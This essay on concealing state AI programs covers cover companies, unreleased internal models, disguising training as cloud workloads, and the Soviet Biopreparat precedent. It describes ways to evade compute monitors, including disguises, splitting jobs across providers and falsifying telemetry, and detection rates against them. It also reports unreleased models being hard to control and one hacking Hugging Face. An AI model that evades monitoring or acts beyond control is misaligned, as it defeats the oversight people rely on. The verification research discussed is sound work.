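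*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts the prediction for AI in general but not for superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which sets it apart from most civilian AI, and no economy would yet depend on its product. States could also protect their secrets by keeping the training chips away from the computers that run military AI. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that distributed training or more efficient algorithms would weaken this argument. A bigger problem is that the leading AI companies also train the largest models in the largest data centers, so a superintelligence project would stand out much less from their normal business than from a hospital's AI system.

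New equipment could make inspections less revealing. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose hardware in data centers and building a jointly checked facility that would confirm compliance without exposing the underlying work. Daley is less confident, because monitors might learn how quickly a state can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. He regards it as conjecture that any system could hide all this from a rival government. AI seems to belong in the dead zone until somebody builds and tests such a system.

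### A state project inside a private company

A government could run a secret project through a company with a real business. The company would buy chips and hire researchers for its public products, and a few executives would know that some of the work had another purpose. This cover story would be much stronger than Iran's claim that its Natanz site was for stopping the spread of desert, because most of the company's story would be true.

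Western suspicion of such arrangements centers on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping has promoted since the mid-2010s. The policy encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, facilities and people. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China began a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in April 2026. They reported that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Their report has an annex on the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, a developer on the US Entity List.

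State money gives Beijing influence over these companies, but it is weak evidence of a hidden project. The committees themselves describe a strategy of selling cheap models abroad to win customers and make them dependent. A government pursuing that strategy would subsidize compute whether or not it had a secret program.

An analyst in Beijing faces the same difficulty with American companies. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that Claude was running in a Top Secret environment to help the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluate risks. In 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics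 say the agreement leaves broad room for military use. The government has also become involved in deciding who gets access to private companies' frontier models, a role that Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes as opaque.

A Chinese analyst can read about these deals in the press, but cannot learn from the coverage what the models do on classified networks, or whether a training run in an OpenAI data center is for the government or for paying customers. The American dispute took place in public, while a Chinese company that refused its government would probably have to do so quietly. This makes relations between government and companies easier to follow in the United States, but it does not reveal what the chips are computing, and in both countries who owns the chips is a poor guide to what they are used for.

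### Military work booked as civilian research

An armed force could also use a civilian cluster and record the work as a university or commercial project. This is a smaller deception, since only the people who submit and approve the job need to know about it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that militaries already rely on public cloud services, general-purpose models and civilian researchers. Their presence on a civilian cluster therefore need not be suspicious.

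China is building a national computing grid that will pool capacity from national, local and smaller centers, partly to help small businesses. Its industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops (1,882 × 10^18 operations a second), according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The headline's comparison is misleading because it sets the ministry's figure against a public ranking of supercomputers that uses more demanding arithmetic and to which China no longer submits its best machines.

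At the H100's 10^15 operations a second, the ministry's total would be about 1.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e), if the ministry used a similar number format. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply nearly the same number, so the ministry's figure is poor evidence of a huge secret stock of chips. The figure also does not show who is using the chips, and a shared grid would make that harder to find out.

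Labeling military work as research would hide small jobs better than a frontier training run. Officers would hesitate to put secret data on a shared machine, and a job that filled 10,000 chips for three months would attract attention on most university clusters. But an armed force might never need to disguise a run that large, because it could adapt an already trained general model with far less compute.

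### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can hide its strongest model by not releasing it, without having to falsify any records. Until recently this looked like an unlikely way to hide a major advance, because AI companies earn money by selling access to their models. Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that commercial incentives would keep breakthroughs public, but warned that an open commercial business could provide cover for military work.

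Events in 2026 weakened that assumption. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its top public model, Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic called such exploratory models a standard part of its research and said Model 2 improved less on Mythos than Mythos had on Opus 4.6. But it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. A foreign intelligence service will know even less about such a model than its developer does.

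In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Someone who tested only the public version would underestimate what Astra could do.

By November the gap had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic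 replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

Both companies were seeking investors that autumn, which gave them a reason to let people believe they had better unreleased models, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Their models' mathematical results are stronger evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

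No state was hiding these projects from rivals. The public learned about the models from company reports, published proofs and employees who talked to reporters. It also learned from accidents. Mills says, for example, that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A state that wanted secrecy could forbid the reports and proofs, but it would have more trouble preventing accidents and leaks.

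Internal use can also be valuable enough to justify giving up sales. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A company could use its best model to design the next one and sell only older models. Anyone who judged its progress by its products would then be at least one generation behind. A government could also take over a finished but unreleased model without a new training run that others could detect.

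### Whether other signs reveal the purpose

Critics of the hiding-in-plain-sight argument can point out that a weapons program needs more than chips, and that its other activities could expose it. It may hire people with security clearances, install guards, disconnect its computers from the internet and stop publishing research, and someone will eventually use what it makes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of monitoring devices built into AI hardware, accepts that many states may trust their intelligence services to identify all the relevant military sites. In that case they would not need to check civilian compute.

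Leading AI companies show most of these signs for ordinary reasons. They guard their buildings and isolate their networks to prevent theft, and they keep research private because competitors would copy it. Companies with government contracts need cleared staff. When nuclear specialists worked with Claude in a Top Secret environment, Anthropic described the work as a test of the model's risks. An outsider who knew only who took part could not have distinguished it from a weapons program.

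Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of covert projects have unusually tight security, but so do 60 percent of ordinary frontier companies. An analyst who put the chance that a company was running a covert project at 1 in 20, and then discovered tight security, should raise that estimate only to about 1 in 14. Several such signs together would be more persuasive, unless they all had the same innocent cause, such as fear of espionage.

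How an AI system is used is a more reliable sign of its purpose, but that sign often comes late. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot limit a technology, they should regulate its use, though they acknowledge that states would then respond only after the damage. The hardware study adds that some high-risk military uses may not depend on any easily detected facility. If a company uses a model to speed up its own AI research, outsiders may see nothing until the results appear.

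The objection is strongest for leaks by employees. An engineer who knows a run's purpose can reveal more than satellite images can, and a large company has many employees who might find out. But a project that depends on a few insiders keeping quiet could still stay secret long enough to finish a 90-day run.

Without such an insider, inspectors have to enter a facility to determine its purpose. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate nuclear facilities, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." States accepted nuclear inspections partly because the inspectors would learn little else. An AI data center may hold both a company's most valuable secrets and an army's software, so its owners have much more to lose by admitting inspectors.

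An openly owned data center is probably the best cover available today, because no foreign inspector has the right to examine its workload. It would be a worse choice under a treaty that put monitoring equipment in every declared site, since a cheating state would have reason to move its project to an undeclared one. Open ownership also gives little protection against the sabotage that MAIM threatens, because a rival that merely suspected the building's purpose would already know where to attack.

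## Passing off training runs as ordinary cloud workloads

A state could also run a covert project on AI chips rented by the hour from cloud companies. It could then use 10,000 chips without smuggling them in, getting a building permit or constructing a power station. But cloud providers know a good deal about what their customers do, so a front company that rents abroad has to deceive its provider. A ministry that rents at home can probably tell the provider to keep quiet, and foreign governments would then have to rely on spies or a treaty to detect the project.

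### What the provider knows

A customer opens an account with a name and a means of payment, then requests servers. The provider's software assigns the machines, starts them and meters their use. The customer then loads its own code and data, which the provider normally does not read. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already store technical data about large AI jobs to bill customers, manage capacity and check whether they delivered the promised service.

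The bill alone can be revealing. The opening example, 10,000 H100s for 90 days, comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost about $43 million. Other measurements help to distinguish training a large model from serving, which means answering users' requests with a finished one:

| What the provider can measure | Large training run | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
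| Chips and duration | Thousands at once, for weeks or months | Often grows and shrinks with demand |
| Arrangement | One tightly linked cluster | Many separate groups, each with its own copy of the model |
| Power draw | High, with a dip about once a second | Irregular |
| Traffic between chips | Very large, regular exchanges | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | A constant flow of questions and answers |

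These differences follow from how training works. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the numbers in the model should change. The chips then pool their results, and all of them wait for the slowest. Thousands of chips calculate and wait at the same time, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls. Serving users doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive at random and the software constantly redistributes the work.

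Chips in a training run also send each other far more data than a user receives. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of changes to the parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes.

### Experiments in recognizing training

In 2026, three groups of researchers tested how well software could recognize training from signals like these. The largest experiment used readings that Nvidia chips already report. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training and serving models, as well as unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, identified whether a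 chip was training a model with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to beat their own classifier, using 20 families of disguise over five rounds. It caught an average of 92 percent of training hidden by disguises it had not encountered before. The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked, and it caught only 43 to 87 percent of those. When the disguised training ran on several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This result is encouraging because any frontier run uses many chips, but the largest machine in the experiment had only eight.

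A cloud provider controls the machines it rents out, so a customer cannot easily falsify these readings. An owner hiding its own training could falsify them, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results would then depend on tamper-proof hardware that chips do not yet have.

An inspector could identify a chip's workload without trusting the chip by clamping a probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with a single H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measuring the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and told training, serving and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief fall in power when the chip updated the model, a step limited by memory speed rather than calculation.

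Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Their software caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, even when it had no earlier examples of that disguise. For the fourth, the detection rate was somewhere between 48 and 88 percent. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so an unfamiliar disguise might still succeed.

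Fitting a probe to every chip at a site with 100,000 chips would be a huge job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter on the building's power supply would be enough. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one in which a single large job used nine-tenths of the AI power. In five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

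Of the eight simulated disguises, only an extremely irregular schedule hid the rhythm well. Its most effective version escaped detection in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. Longer metering would have caught almost none of the rest.

In a test on a very small language model, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93 percent. If that held for a frontier model, the 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips. A government that feared an attack might accept such a delay, but a company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept it.

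In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify workloads from outside measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state was trying to hide them. The 2026 results are better than this suggested, but they come from small machines and a simulated building, and a few researchers designed the disguises rather than an intelligence service.

### One prohibited job in 10,000

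Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a million cloud jobs break the rules, and a classifier correctly labels 99 percent of both the violating and the compliant jobs. It would flag 99 of the violating jobs, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 compliant ones. Investigators would have to look into about 101 compliant jobs for every violating one.

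If one job in 10,000 were training, a classifier with the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured would wrongly flag about 310 jobs for every training run it correctly flagged. In their experiment, more than 97 percent of the runs the classifier labeled as training were training, because training made up about six in ten of all the runs.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. An equally accurate second test, run on the flagged jobs, would leave about 100 innocent jobs and 98 guilty ones flagged. In practice, both tests may well flag the same innocent jobs. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some lawful serving has a rhythm like that of training, such as running a model over a large batch of test questions.

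Filtering by size works better, because a provider already knows how many chips each customer rents. If only 200 of the million jobs used thousands of chips for a month or more, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce at most two false alarms. Investigating the jobs that the classifier correctly identified would be harder. Training a large model is usually legal, so most of those jobs would be innocent too, and someone would have to ask the customers what they were training and check the answers.

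### When the work is split, or looks like serving

The size filter is much less useful if a customer divides a large job into smaller ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) calls this "structuring", a banking term for breaking up payments to stay below a reporting limit. Twenty customers with 500 chips each don't stand out the way one customer with 10,000 does, because many ordinary companies rent 500.

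If one provider hosts all 20 accounts, it can still compare their payment details, working hours and traffic. Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for customers who pose as several people, to enforce their terms of service. If the accounts are with different providers, nobody holds all the records. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but competitors may be reluctant to reveal their customers to one another, and providers in rival countries may be even more reluctant. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), lists the splitting of work among accounts, providers and clusters as an unsolved problem in classifying workloads.

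Sharing records would also help only if each provider could recognize its part of the run. Traffic between the sites might reveal the run, but this becomes less likely as distributed training improves.

Training is also becoming more like serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is the same computation as answering users, and it can use most of the chips. If 8,000 of 10,000 chips were producing attempts, only 2,000 would show the usual signs of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and serving may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

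A provider might notice that these chips were producing a lot of text and that little of it left the data center. But a company testing a model or generating synthetic data would show much the same pattern. Some of the activity that most worries governments may not be training. The "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter, for example, would consist partly of trained models doing research, which is a form of inference.

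### Checks that need more access

Other checks depend less on what a job looks like from outside, but they need more help from the provider or the state where the chips are.

Customer identification is the least demanding check. Banks must identify their customers and their customers' ultimate owners, and Egan and Heim proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The host state would have to require the checks and keep company registers that name the real owners. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024 under an executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Identification would catch careless front companies. It would be less effective against a firm like Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners C4ADS could not firmly tie to China, and would not expose a respectable company with a secret government contract.

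Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules for providers to large companies that use their own chips. This would close an obvious gap in theory, but those companies would be vouching for themselves.

Compute accounting starts from the total chip-hours available at a site. The owner provides a register of every job, and the verifier tests the register and calculates how many chip-hours remain unexplained. If too few remain for a forbidden run, the site passes, even if the verifier never learns what every chip was doing. The method requires the host state to let someone count the chips and inspect the records.

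The larger the site, the larger the share of its computing the verifier has to confirm. A site with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the verifier confirms 95 percent of them, about 2.2 million remain, a tenth of what the opening example needs. Google's Omaha site, with its estimated 199,000 H100e, would have about 430 million, and confirming 95 percent would leave 21.5 million, almost exactly enough for the whole run. A meter on the power supply would be of limited help, because the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of useful computing. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy use sets only a weak limit on hidden computing when the operator is trying to cheat.

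The verifier could check the register against logs kept by the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip's built-in software occasionally save a snapshot of its work. Inspectors would later choose chips at random and compare their snapshots with the declared jobs. Shavit proved that a cheater cannot lower the chance of detection by spreading the same computation over more chips for less time each.

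Spreading a training run over more chips for less time can make it easier to detect by sampling. Suppose inspectors can sample from 100,000 chips, and each saves a snapshot at random about once every 30 days. If a run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, about 95 percent of those chips will hold at least one snapshot from it. A randomly chosen chip then has a 9.5 percent chance of exposing the run, and a sample of 30 chips has a 95 percent chance. If the same run uses 40,000 chips for 22.5 days, only 53 percent of those chips will hold a snapshot from it, but four times as many chips are involved, so the chance for each sampled chip rises to 21 percent.

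The method works only if nobody can alter the chips' software and inspectors can sample any chip. The host state would have to give inspectors the chips or their logs, and probably replace older, insecure chips. Baker and colleagues say some of the needed security features are already common in AI chips, but they don't expect built-in checks to withstand a determined state without much more research.

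The strongest evidence would come from repeating some of the work. The owner supplies the code, data and saved states for its declared jobs. The verifier picks short segments at random, runs them again on a trusted computer and compares the results. A mismatch could show that a job declared as weather simulation had been something else. If 5 percent of the segments were false, 60 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

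Baker and colleagues identify several technical obstacles. The same AI job does not always give identical results, so the verifier needs a way to distinguish harmless variation from a false declaration. A cheater could also design code or data to pass partial checks, or count duplicated work twice to inflate the chip-hours it appears to use.

The trusted computer is a bigger difficulty, because the verifier has to believe its results and the owner has to believe it won't leak secret models and code. Scher and Thiergart call such computing infrastructure "a tall order" for rival states.

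Another approach that Scher and Thiergart find promising is to make large training runs impractical on chips meant for serving users. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside, which could carry answers to users but not the gigabytes of model updates that training produces. Inspectors would need to check the cables and network equipment, but not the code. The limits would probably be less effective against reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate the model's attempts at tasks mainly send out text.

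| Check | What the host state has to allow | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Identity checks by providers and access to ownership records | Ordinary billing checks, and ownership checks under a new US rule |
| Classifying workloads | Access to providers' readings, or meters on site | Experiments on up to eight chips, and simulations |
| Compute accounting | A full count of chips and a register of jobs | Providers' own records, without independent checks |
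| Chip logs | Secure chips, and inspectors who can sample them | Some security features, but no complete system |
| Re-running work | Access to code, data and saved states through a trusted computer | Proposals and early research |
| Limits on connections | Changes to network equipment, and continuing inspection | The basic technology |

Providers could start identifying customers and sorting jobs by size now, without a treaty, though these checks are the easiest for a government to defeat within its own borders. Stronger checks need that government's cooperation. A state with nothing to hide might agree to them if it wanted proof that its rival had nothing to hide either.

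### The law on renting controlled chips

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad that American export controls barred them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). INF Tech's deal for chips in Jakarta therefore appears to have been legal.

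In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

Since November 19, 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule has required an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The data center's owner also needs a license if it starts providing such a service later. The Bureau requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners.

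"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. With that many chips, the opening example would take more than three years instead of 90 days. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would exceed the limit several times over.

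According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data center or to several that share resources as a unified whole. Access spread among unconnected data centers could therefore stay below it, so splitting work is a legal problem too. Data centers already providing such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau is taking comments until January 19, so the details may still change.

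The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. A provider that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer's chips are doing. The 2026 experiments would not provide that information, because they distinguished training from other work but did not distinguish a shopping site's model from a general-purpose one.

The Bureau describes the measure as aimed at foreign data centers, so its effect on chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States is less clear. It also does little about chips already in China, where a state project would probably prefer to rent.

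## Biopreparat: a weapons program inside a civilian industry

The Soviet organization Biopreparat produced medicines and vaccines while running a large part of the biggest biological weapons program in history. It is the closest precedent for hiding a frontier AI project inside a working company. The Soviet Union relied mainly on lies about what went on inside Biopreparat's institutes, whereas Iran and Syria tried to keep foreigners from finding or recognizing a site.

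### A treaty without inspectors

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons program, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to the historian Milton Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. States could therefore still do defensive research, and nobody had the right to check that it was defensive.

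At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a weapons program that dated from 1928. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

Soviet officials claimed to doubt that the United States had ended its biological weapons program. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the KGB told weapons scientists the American program was continuing. In one version of this claim, the United States had moved the program into universities and private companies.

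American agencies had encouraged this belief. After the 1969 announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American program still existed. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended that year. Leitenberg found no sign that it influenced the Soviet decision. A government that suspects a rival of hiding weapons work in ordinary companies is hard to reassure, because finding no evidence is also what it would expect if the work were well hidden.

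### The organization and its cover stories

The Soviet government ordered the creation of Biopreparat in a secret 1971 edict and set it up in April 1974. It formally belonged to the state agency for the microbiological industry, but a general ran it and it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which was in charge of biological weapons. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so another such organization did not look odd. A further edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

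Some of the scientists who pushed for the program seem to have wanted the laboratories more than the weapons, so civilian science was one of the reasons Biopreparat existed as well as its cover. Soviet biology had fallen decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists told him much the same about Ovchinnikov's motives.

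In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites and estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and military laboratories another 15,000. Together these figures match the 65,000 given for the whole Soviet program in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history. Lower estimates put Biopreparat's own staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Some of the 52 sites were only workshops, garages or cover operations. The core was four large research institutes, at Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and Lyubuchany, and a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The agriculture and health ministries had their own weapons facilities.

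Davis says civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. Yet by 1988 Biopreparat controlled Soviet production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and was dealing with Western drug companies. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the 15 percent applies mainly to the research institutes and not to ordinary drug factories. Either way, visitors and local people could see real products.

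The institutes had different cover stories for different audiences. CISSM (2013), a presentation of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's findings at the University of Maryland, describes three levels:

- The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian research. Local people heard this version.
- The "closed legend" was that it also did secret work to defend the country against biological attack.
- The truth, that the work was for offensive weapons, was officially only for people with a special clearance. At the Koltsovo institute, known as Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had it.

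The closed legend could explain things that the open one could not, such as why a vaccine institute needed so much security. It told employees who wondered about this that their work was patriotic and legal under the treaty.

Many employees probably guessed the truth anyway. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone very naive could fail to understand what the work was for. The clearance figures count the people who could read the secret documents, so they probably understate how many knew what the institute was doing.

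Each institute had a post office box number for an address and two KGB departments to control its documents and communications. When the treaty took effect, the newspaper *Pravda* reported it but left out the articles that banned biological weapons and required states to destroy them. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. Scientists at the military laboratories knew about it, but their superiors told them the Americans were cheating.

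According to Zilinskas, the program had a higher classification than the Soviet nuclear program because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were illegal. According to CISSM's presentation, only four leaders knew everything about the program by 1990: the defense minister, the head of the KGB, the Politburo member for military industry and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev may have known less than this, since Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to him.

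### What satellites could not settle

American satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but whether it was violating the treaty depended on what the equipment inside was growing and why. Vaccine plants and weapons plants both use fermenters and clean rooms, and the treaty allowed defensive research. Even proof that a laboratory was handling a dangerous germ would therefore not have proved a violation.

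Some of the plants really were civilian most of the time. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight production facilities that the government kept ready to make weapons within a year if it expected a major war. Several of them made ordinary products in the meantime. A peacetime satellite image of such a plant would accurately show a working civilian factory, but it would not reveal the plan to use the plant for weapons.

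The program's scale was a better clue. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency argued publicly that the Soviet effort was far too large for any reasonable defensive purpose. The agency was right, but measuring the effort required knowing which buildings to count, and the civilian industry made that uncertain.

Western governments had also largely stopped looking for biological weapons programs. Davis writes that after the United States gave up its weapons and the treaty opened for signature, governments cut budgets, closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the specialists who could have recognized one. In 1979 a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous".

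### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The first strong clue to a Soviet weapons program came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals that was closed to foreigners, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979. The anthrax came from Compound 19, a military laboratory that was not part of Biopreparat, so the outbreak raised suspicion of a weapons program without revealing its civilian half.

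News of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace the American response. Analysts reexamined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit by the defense minister. This evidence had been in their files for about six months, but they had no reason to look for it until the émigré reports appeared.

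The Soviet government said people had eaten tainted meat. This was a good cover story because anthrax was common among animals in the region, and some livestock had died of it. In March 1980 the state news agency Tass accused Washington of inventing the accident to justify an arms race.

According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to consult on the case early in 1980. American analysts thought that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had fallen ill later from contaminated meat, since the deaths continued for nearly two months. Meselson doubted this explanation and pointed out that the reports, mostly secondhand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no evidence of the intestinal disease that bad meat would cause. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk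 at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators later found unsubstantiated.

In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States, with autopsy data. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all of them to infected animals or meat. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. He and the other scientists who accepted the story were wrong, because they gave too much weight to medical evidence that the accused government had selected. Some of their doubts were reasonable, since early reports had put the deaths at a thousand or more and the CIA's explanation was also partly wrong.

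Meselson finally got into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with relatives, local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of the dead that the government had compiled to compensate families.

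The team then worked out where each victim had been in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and could place 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who normally lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip that day but rarely during the rest of April. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

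Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the military facility. The study is convincing because the data on addresses, class dates, wind and animal deaths came from separate sources and agreed. The study also overturned a view Meselson had defended in public.

The map showed where the spores came from but not why the laboratory had them. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allowed. Meselson thought the amount released might have been small enough to fit defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger. The best evidence on that point came from people who had worked in the program, who said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at a plant that was producing anthrax.

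### Pasechnik, the visits of 1991 and Alibek

Western governments learned about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of its Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described a program about ten times as large as Western agencies had suspected.

Soviet leaders knew what he could reveal and decided to keep lying. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal documents from those months. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defense minister objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

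The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on May 14, 1990. When Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, brought a draft reply to the Foreign Ministry, a deputy minister told him that "none of what is written here is true". In August the foreign minister nevertheless assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

In January 1991, after long negotiations, British and American specialists visited four sites. Pasechnik had defected more than a year earlier, so Soviet officials had had time to prepare. The visitors found clean, sterile tanks and laboratories without equipment, and their hosts denied everything. The visitors left more suspicious than before, but without Pasechnik's account they would have had much less reason to doubt the denials.

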